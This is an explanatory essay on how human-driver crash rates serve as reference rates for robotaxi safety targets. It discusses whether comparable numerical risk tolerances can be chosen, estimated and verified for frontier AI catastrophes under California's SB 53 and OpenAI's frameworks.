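# Human driver baselines and the missing reference rate for frontier AI catastrophe

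## What a reference rate does in a safety target

Safety engineers often judge a new machine against the record of whatever did the job before it. For automated vehicles, that record is the crash rate of human drivers, measured from police reports and mileage statistics. A company that wants to run driverless cars can compare its own crash rate with that one. Some developers and regulators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would like to set numerical limits on catastrophic risk in the same way. But they have no such record, and people who work on AI governance disagree about how much that matters.

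Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that, per million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The counting is open to dispute, but both rates are in crashes per million miles, so anyone can divide one by the other.

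A developer that has finished training a frontier model may want to know how likely its release is to contribute to a disaster, such as a biological attack that kills thousands. The developer would need to compare any forecast with the rate at which the existing way of doing the model's job causes such disasters. There is no count to base that rate on, because no such disaster has happened. The unit of exposure is also undefined. It might be queries, users or months on the market, and nothing about the model determines which. It is also hard to say what the existing way of doing the job is when the system writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts.

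### Terms

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, following the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. By this definition, "this could kill thousands" doesn't fully describe a risk because it leaves out the likelihood, and neither does "one in a million" without a stated harm.

A **reference rate** is a measured frequency of some harm per unit of activity, against which people compare a new system. Many writers call it a baseline. The unit of activity is the **exposure unit**: a mile for cars, a flight hour for aircraft, a reactor-year for nuclear power. A count of accidents without one is nearly worthless. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, that people would certainly or possibly have reported to the police, against 64 by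 Waymo. That does not make Cruise the safer of the two. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for a rate, and so, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, nobody can know how common crashes are among the other companies' vehicles. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which carried out the study.)

The **incumbent** is the existing way of doing the same job, here the human driver. A reference rate describes how much harm the incumbent does, but it does not set a limit by itself.

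The limit is the **risk tolerance**, a stated maximum probability of a stated harm over a stated exposure. Much writing on AI calls this a "risk threshold." Koessler and colleagues cite two from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Both specify the harm, the probability and the exposure, and neither is defined relative to an incumbent. The same paper has a template for an AI version, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause some amount of damage must not rise by more than some number of percentage points. Anyone using the template would also have to add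 an exposure, because a rise of a tenth of a percentage point per year is a different limit from the same rise over a model's whole service life.

A **target** is a risk tolerance stated so that an outsider can check whether a developer meets it. Turning a tolerance into a target can be hard. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to accumulate a billion flight hours, so nobody can confirm the aviation figure by counting failures in flight. The figure becomes a target only once the regulator and manufacturer agree on what evidence to accept instead.

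### Choosing, estimating and verifying

The human crash rate is so useful in driving partly because a single number serves three separate purposes, which also makes those purposes easy to confuse.

A reference rate helps people choose a tolerable number. A city that doesn't know how many robotaxi crashes to tolerate can start with the rate it already tolerates from human drivers and set a ceiling of 4.06 crashes per million miles. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French initials as GAMAB, roughly "at least as good overall". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a requirement that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A regulator could reasonably ask for half the human rate, or a tenth of it, because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive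 drivers. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

A reference rate also helps people estimate a new system's risk when the system's own record is limited. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, but zero is not a believable long-run rate for any car. About one in 184 of the police-reported human crash involvements in their comparison was fatal. If the same proportion of Waymo's crashes were fatal, its 1.28 crashes per million miles would imply about seven fatal crashes per billion miles.

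That "if" matters a lot. There are enough injury crashes to check the same arithmetic, which predicts 0.47 per million miles, but the researchers counted 0.28. One reason is that about half the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to hurt. The borrowed proportion is therefore off by a fair amount, but an analyst is still much better off with it than with only the zero.

The third task is verification, where the human rate is the threshold that the results have to fall below. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 of the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The whole interval is well under 1, which supports the claim that these cars crash less often than local human drivers. The study also had a human reference rate for deaths, but too few miles to test the corresponding claim. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crash involvements, so a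 fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have none over that distance about a third of the time by chance.

These tasks are separate. A legislature can announce a tolerance without knowing whether any product meets it, and an insurer can estimate a risk without judging whether anyone ought to bear it. A developer can have both a tolerance and an estimate that falls below it, but no way to check the estimate except to wait for an accident. A good reference rate provides one number for all of these tasks. Without one, each task needs its own substitute, and a substitute that helps in choosing a tolerance may be no help in checking an estimate.

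### What counts as a frontier AI catastrophe

A tolerance needs a stated harm, and California has made the most detailed official attempt to state one for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's alert, calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The act, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

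The incident must also be of a listed kind. In it the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

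The act also excludes information that a person could have found publicly, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this general type. This exclusion builds a small comparison with a world without the model into the definition of the harm. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, where the model did not materially contribute. Anyone counting catastrophes under this law would therefore have to decide whether the model helped cause each one. Crash researchers have an easier task, because it is usually clear whether a car was in a crash.

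OpenAI's threshold is much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for managing the most serious risks from its models, uses "severe harm" to mean that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company adds that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach and introduced a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match it to new legal requirements, including California's. The companion includes under "systemic risk" the foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models, and much of that wording comes from California's law.

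Because these definitions differ, two developers could publish the same probability and mean quite different things by it. An incident with 300 dead could be a catastrophe under the California act but would fall well short of OpenAI's "severe harm". California counts property damage from a single incident, while OpenAI's definition covers economic damage generally and has no single-incident condition. A limit of one in a million per year would be far stricter if applied to California's definition than to OpenAI's, since many more conceivable incidents meet the lower threshold.

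Both definitions specify how severe the harm must be, but neither sets a maximum probability. They describe likelihood only with the adjectives "foreseeable" and "material". The act does require large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a developer can meet the requirement without stating how likely a catastrophe is.

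A workable general definition of a frontier AI catastrophe is a single event of mass death or comparable damage to which one of the most capable general-purpose AI models materially contributed. This is closer to California's definition than to OpenAI's. It doesn't specify how many deaths count as "mass", so anyone who quotes a probability has to state the threshold they used.

### Three readings of "impossible"

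People who doubt that frontier AI can have numerical risk limits often point to the lack of historical data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, lists this lack among the reasons why risk thresholds are hard to set. The strongest form of the objection is that a risk tolerance cannot be quantified without a reference rate.

The word "quantified" limits the claim to numerical tolerances. Koessler and colleagues note that a tolerance can also be qualitative ("only proceed if risk is deemed low"), although regulators seem to use that form very rarely. They also list ways of accepting a risk with no threshold at all, such as requiring that it be as low as reasonably practicable. Adopting either kind of rule doesn't require a crash record. The claim about numerical tolerances has at least three meanings, one for each use of the human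 crash rate.

It could mean that nobody can *choose* a number. A limit of one catastrophe in a million years would then be arbitrary, because no one could explain why it should not be one in a thousand. We can test this reading by looking for defensible grounds for setting a maximum probability for a harm that has never occurred. These might include the risks people already tolerate from other kinds of disaster, or an explicit weighing of costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues set out the trade-offs involved: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of this. If such considerations can narrow the range to a figure that a legislature could defend in public, this reading is false, whether or not anyone can measure the risk of a particular model.

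The missing reference rate could mean that nobody can *estimate* the probability of a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues name historical data, models and expert judgement among the sources of a likelihood, and a missing reference rate removes only the historical data. But they also call present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, so the remaining sources may not be worth much. An estimate helps with the decision only if its whole range falls on one side of the tolerance. If the tolerance is one in a million per year and analysts estimate "somewhere between one in a hundred million and one in a thousand", the estimate doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. To rule out this reading, someone would need a method that gives estimates clearly above or below the tolerance, at least for some AI models.

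Or it could mean that nobody can verify the estimate. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million per year and a critic puts it at one in a hundred. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, but a year without a catastrophe would be very little evidence for either one, because the developer was nearly certain of such a year and the critic gave it a 99% chance. The estimate can be verified only if someone other than the developer can observe something, short of the catastrophe itself, that would differ depending on who is right.

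Passing one of these tests does not mean passing the others. A parliament could adopt a well-argued tolerance without any progress on estimation or verification. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds now, use them to decide which model capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on those capabilities when making decisions. This advice makes sense if people can already choose a number but cannot yet estimate the risk well enough to hold a model to it.

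## How the human crash rate is measured

Nobody publishes a human crash rate that can be compared directly with that of robotaxis, so researchers calculate one from police reports and mileage estimates. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, using public data from 2022 for the whole United States and for three counties where robotaxis were running. All six researchers worked for Waymo, which now bases its published safety figures on their method. Some of the choices made in the method change the estimated human rate by a third or more.

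### Counting vehicles instead of crashes

American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022 over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the total number of vehicles involved was higher, at 10,528,849. Dividing that number by the same mileage gives the **crashed-vehicle rate**, 3.3 per million miles.

Only the 3.3 figure is comparable with a robotaxi fleet's rate, because a fleet operator counts every crash involving one of its cars and divides by the miles its own cars drove. Waymo's safety-data page gives the example of two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of them. Comparing its one crash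 per 100 miles with the humans' combined one per 200 would wrongly make it look twice as dangerous.

At the national average of 1.78 vehicles per crash, the same mistake makes a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look 78% worse. Scanlon and colleagues found it in five earlier publications. Waymo has a commercial reason to point out an error that makes human drivers look safer, but the arithmetic is right.

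### Matching the vehicles, the roads and the routes

Robotaxis are passenger cars, and Waymo's comparisons cover only its driving on surface streets. Scanlon and colleagues therefore took heavy vehicles and motorcycles out of the human data, and then highways and interstates. Taking out the highways matters more. In San Francisco it removes 55% of passenger-vehicle miles but only 41% of the crashed vehicles, because highway miles are relatively safe, and the human rate goes up by a third. (Some of the same researchers have since built separate freeway benchmarks, in Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues' *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.)

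A county average still gives a mile downtown the same weight as a mile in a quiet suburb. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and worked out the human crash rate in each one. They then averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the miles Waymo drove there:

adjusted human rate = sum over cells of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

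Suppose human drivers in a city have 2 crashed vehicles per million miles in its calm half and 8 in its busy half. If they split their driving evenly between the halves, their overall rate is 5. The benchmark for a fleet that does 80% of its driving in the busy half should be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8.

The table shows the human rate at each of these steps, in police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles. The last row uses the distribution of Waymo's 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024.

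| Human driving counted | United States | Phoenix area | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 3.29 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 2.63 |
| Passenger vehicles, all roads | 3.43 | 3.93 | 4.39 | 2.81 |
| Passenger vehicles, surface streets | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| The same, weighted by Waymo's routes | – | 4.91 | 8.08 | about 4.1 |

The San Francisco figure nearly doubles from top to bottom. Waymo's employees designed the steps, and every step raises the human rate, which makes Waymo look better. That is a reason to check them, but each one follows from where the cars drove. The route adjustment at first made Waymo look worse. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes per mile than the rest of the city, so the adjustment lowered the human benchmark for those miles.

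The adjustment for place is still coarse. Waymo did 40.5% of its San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers, and most kinds of crash are more frequent per mile at those hours. Chen and colleagues estimated that correcting for the hour alone would raise the city's injury-crash benchmark by another 5%. They could not correct for hour and place together because the road-level mileage data are annual averages. They also could not correct for differences between drivers within the same map cell.

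### Severity and unreported crashes

Police-reported crashes are hard to compare because robotaxi companies and human drivers report different things. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, federal rules required the companies to report any impact that damaged property, however slightly. The threshold for a police report is $1,000 of damage in California, $300 in Arizona, and a vehicle that needs towing in Pennsylvania. Many drivers do not report crashes that meet the threshold.

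One remedy is to correct the human count upwards. Researchers for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimated that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of non-fatal injury crashes are not reported to the police. Police files would then hold 68% of non-fatal injury crashes, so an analyst divides the count by 0.68. This raises the national injury-crash rate on surface streets from 1.21 to 1.76 per million miles.

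The correction for unreported crashes is unreliable when damage is minor. Using the 60% estimate, Scanlon and colleagues get 8.94 crashed vehicles per million miles at the lowest severity. A study that followed ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors put the unreported share at 84%, which gives a rate of 19.8. A fleet with a rate of 12 would be worse than human drivers by the first estimate and much better by the second.

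The alternative is to compare only the more severe crashes, which people report more reliably. Scanlon and colleagues prefer to compare crashes that involve an airbag deployment, serious injury or death for this reason, although the records of these crashes also have gaps. When San Francisco's health department checked hospital records, it found no police report for 39% of the severely injured vehicle occupants.

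Scanlon and colleagues advise against using tow-aways to measure crash severity, because a fleet operator may tow a car that has only a damaged sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) has since found strong evidence for this in the federal reports of all robotaxi operators. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 for the other party's vehicle, even though the automated vehicle was more often the one hit while stationary.

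The size of the result also depends on the severity of the crashes counted, so a claim about how much safer one driver is than another must specify the kind of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. They found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark, but 85% fewer crashes with any reported injury (later papers cite 80%).

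Researchers have tried to agree on these choices in advance. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out recommendations for studies that compare automated and human crash records. Its main recommendation is that crashes and miles come from the same places, road types and operating conditions. The researchers came from Waymo, its then rival Cruise, the insurer Swiss Re, IIHS and several universities. The checklist should also help readers judge the quality of a study, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024).

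The checklist also warns against quoting miles per crash, because equal increases can reflect different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash means half as many crashes over the same distance, while going from 750,000 to a million means only a quarter fewer.

### Waymo's own results

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. For crashes with any reported injury, the rate is 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for the human benchmark.

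Rounding a rate to 0.01 removes most of its information, but the underlying counts can be recovered. Waymo states that it had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. Human drivers would therefore have had 55 ÷ 0.9482, or 58, serious crashes, and Waymo had 3. The counts for the other outcomes can be recovered the same way. The intervals below come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses and which is a standard way to express uncertainty in counts of rare events.

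| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

Three serious crashes is a small count, and the top of the interval for Waymo's rate is fourteen times the bottom. But even the top is only about 15% of the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Missing records might be a larger problem, because a crash counts as serious only once Waymo has obtained a police report confirming the injury. Until then, Waymo lists its status as unknown. If three more crashes proved to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%. There are too few deaths to test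 for a difference in the death rate alone.

The intervals cover random variation in Waymo's own crash count but not error in the human benchmark. For injury crashes, the largest source of that error is probably the 32% correction, which has no interval of its own because it combines a telephone survey, insurance records and police files. Without the correction, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

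Geography has a larger effect. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates are 0.56 and 0.67. Waymo's reduction is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmarks differ. Measured against the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate would be a 66% reduction. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the expected injury crashes (about 553 of 1,024), so an error in its benchmark would also distort the pooled result.

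*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers, covers an earlier stage of this record, the 56.7 million driverless miles driven up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its federal reports and built the human benchmark from state mileage and police data, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. They found that Waymo had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious-injury crashes than the benchmark.

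They also sorted the crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%, with an interval from 87% to 99%, and none of the eleven types was significantly more frequent than among human drivers. By June 2026, intersections still showed the largest reduction, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected.

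In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle is usually the one in front. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes across all operators, the automated vehicle hit the car ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. Among human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Abrupt braking would also produce this pattern, because it would cause the automated vehicle to be hit more often. Jang found that automated vehicles hit in rear-end crashes were not unusually often at a standstill.

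### The IIHS study and the insurance claims

To calculate their 68% reduction, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi count, whereas the Waymo researchers add unreported crashes to the human count. The IIHS team started with the crash reports that all operators filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene did not.

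Only 22% of the crashes passed. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, but the 68% figure counts only the 64 in which the car was driverless. The human rate is based on about 222 billion miles of driving. IIHS reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

The San Francisco figure differs from Waymo's 90% partly because IIHS counted all crashes serious enough for a police report, including those that only damaged property. Gaps in the state's records may also contribute. California requires police forces to submit injury crashes to its database but not property-damage crashes, and Scanlon and colleagues found suspiciously few property-damage crashes from San Francisco. If human crashes are missing from the count, Waymo's advantage would look smaller than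 it is.

The reasonable-person test is also weakened by its reliance on descriptions that the robotaxi companies write. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to such descriptions, and it counted 27% of the crashes in a comparable set as reportable. But it rejected almost half of the crashes in which a separate field named a police agency, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. The IIHS researchers may have missed some reportable crashes for the same reason, but they would have had to miss about two in every three for Waymo's rate to be as high as the human rate.

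Crashes can also be measured from insurance claims, without relying on police reports. Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against privately owned cars. A first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims against Waymo and no injury claims. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, objected that early Swiss Re work had estimated the human mileage instead of measuring it and had combined San Francisco with Phoenix.

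The later study covers 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its finding as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% against cars of recent model years, which have better safety equipment. Claims depend on legal responsibility, so they are more direct evidence than crash counts of whether the automated car was at fault.

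### The missing rate for sober, attentive drivers

Many people would rather compare a robotaxi with a sober, attentive driver than with all human drivers. Police reports partly identify the crashes such drivers have, because officers record intoxication. But a crash rate also requires mileage, and nobody knows how many miles people drive sober or drunk. Attentive miles are even harder to count, since the same driver can be attentive at one junction and distracted at the next.

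The unknown mileage matters even when the crashes are known. Suppose drunk drivers account for a fifth of all crashed vehicles. Excluding them lowers the human crash rate by 18% if they drive 2% of the miles, but by only 11% if they drive 10%. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but only to test how well its software avoids collisions in particular situations. The company says it cannot turn this model into a crash rate without the missing mileage.

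Professional drivers are another natural comparison, and some mileage data exist for them. Chen and Shladover used Uber's mandatory reports to a California regulator, which showed 2,158 crashes over 139 million miles in San Francisco in 2020, or 15.5 per million miles. Two studies of leased ride-hailing cars in the same city, by the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, gave rates of 36.2 and 50.5. The three figures use different definitions of a crash, and the highest is about three times the lowest, so a usable professional benchmark is still far off. Chen and Shladover could not extend the Uber series because Uber and Lyft had redacted most of their data for the following year.

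### Objections to company-run comparisons

Waymo chooses the method, reports the miles and publishes the result. But it takes its crash data from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it lets others download the data behind its figures and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is better evidence than either of these because researchers outside the company judged which crashes to count, although they still had to take the mileage from Waymo.

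A more specific objection is that some of the drop in injury crashes comes from empty cars rather than better driving. Jang found injuries in 28% of a sample of driverless crashes and in 44% of those with a passenger aboard, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash hurts someone. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and it makes the airbag comparison the most informative of the three in the table.

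Critics also ask about crashes that a robotaxi provokes by stopping in the road. If another vehicle hits the stopped robotaxi, Waymo counts the crash. If two other vehicles collide while avoiding the robotaxi, Waymo doesn't count it, because police records leave out vehicles that weren't hit, and so the human benchmark leaves them out too. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it would miss a kind of harm that robotaxis might cause more often than human drivers do.

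A company's choice of benchmark can determine whether its cars appear safer than human drivers. After its first million driverless miles, Cruise announced 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers, using a rate that drew on the Michigan and Virginia Tech studies. Chen and Shladover suspected that this rate counted some human crashes twice. They compared Cruise's reported crashes in San Francisco with Uber's and found that Cruise had about four times as many per mile. That comparison is also flawed, because Uber drivers may not report every scrape, while Cruise had to. Chen and Shladover considered the driverless samples too small for firm conclusions.

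## How the human rate becomes a target, and where it stops helping

Recent rules for automated vehicles from the European Union, Britain and the United Nations all use human driving as a standard. Only the European rules suggest a number, and it appears in a footnote. The British and UN rules describe a kind of driver whose crash rate nobody has measured.

### Deaths per hour in the European rules

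The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires a manufacturer to show that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services before an authority can approve it. (Comparative requirements like this have names such as "positive risk balance" and GAMAB.) The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where they exist, the performance of carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. A footnote offers an "indicative" criterion of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accident data for European buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

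American statistics count deaths per mile, so a comparison requires an average speed. In 2013 the American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At 30 miles per hour, that becomes:

1.09 × 10^-8 deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10^-7 deaths per hour

The European figure is a little under a third of this. At 15 miles per hour, closer to a taxi's speed in city traffic, the American rate would be 1.6 × 10^-7 and the European figure would be about 60% of that.

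An hourly limit also allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. A shuttle averaging 10 miles per hour could cause one death per 100 million miles and still meet the European figure, while a car averaging 60 could cause only one per 600 million. The choice between hours and miles therefore affects how strict the target is.

The figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result leaves no unreasonable risk. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that public authorities should set the acceptable level of safety. It also wanted the rules to count serious injuries as well as deaths and to become stricter over time. The adopted text still leaves the criteria to the manufacturer, and the footnote mentions only deaths. Counting serious injuries would make the target easier to check, because they are much more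 common and so a difference would show up sooner.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

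The principles are still in draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper dated 17 June, contains ten of them and sets the standard at that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The consultation ran until 9 September. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

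The department considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have or a record as good as that of the safest few percent of drivers, but the draft has none. Its main objection was that British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It also pointed out that collision rates vary between types of road and that some police forces have had trouble with their records. A collision count would come too late anyway, because the Secretary of State has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has a collision record.

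The draft instead describes a careful and competent driver as one who keeps control of the vehicle, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law, and adapts to other road users and the weather. An examiner can check for this behaviour before launch, and the British agencies that test drivers and certify vehicles have already adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more exact reference for automated lane-keeping, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

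The department expects that vehicles that behave this way will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Crash statistics cannot test this directly, because there is no mileage data for such drivers. The same gap affects the draft's tenth principle, under which human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

People also disagree about how strict the standard should be. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it, and several wanted a more ambitious standard. The department answers that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could already be preventing injuries. Waymo makes a similar argument, citing a RAND Corporation model in which deploying slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This argument supports a modest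 target, but it depends on the cars really being slightly safer, so it doesn't justify accepting weak evidence that a car meets the target.

Whether the Act makes roads safer overall also depends on how much people drive. At a fifth of the human crash rate, five robotaxi miles produce as many crashes as one human mile. Robotaxi trips that replace human driving would therefore increase total crashes only if there were more than five robotaxi miles for every human mile replaced. Trips that replace train journeys, however, add road crashes from the first mile, so Waymo's claim that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall driving by more than 80% does not follow.

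The UN rules use almost the same standard as Britain's. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved global rules on automated driving in June 2026, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two instruments, a UN Regulation, calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) only sent out formal notice of the Regulation on 30 July. Countries have six months from then to object, and the Regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

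The UN rules set few pass marks. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The guidance on applying the human standard was still in draft over the summer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard and would allow either a reference driver or a set of behaviours. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different evidence.

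### How many miles a death rate needs

Suppose a regulator insisted on a measured death rate instead. The distance required follows from a short calculation known as the **rule of three**. If a car has a constant probability r of a fatal crash in each mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

With 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

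If the human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10^-8)) without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock popularized this argument in a 2016 RAND report. They concluded that the distance could range from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026). The distance is longest when the fleet is only a little safer than human drivers, because the two rates are then hard to tell apart.

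The European figure is just as hard to confirm. Confirming a rate of one death in ten million hours would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each running 16 hours a day, would need about five years to do that, and a manufacturer seeking approval for a new vehicle has no such fleet.

A fatal crash increases the distance a car must drive to show that it is no worse than a human driver, but the crash does not by itself show that the car is worse. The figures below come from the same kind of calculation and count each death as a separate event.

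| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 ÷ n | 711 million |

A fatal crash counts even if the other driver caused it, because the human rate also includes drivers who were hit by somebody else.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, although robotaxi companies keep changing their software. Strictly, the count of miles should restart from zero with each new version. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because dividing them up would leave too few for most comparisons. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the good record of earlier versions could make a dangerous new one hard to detect until it had driven many miles.

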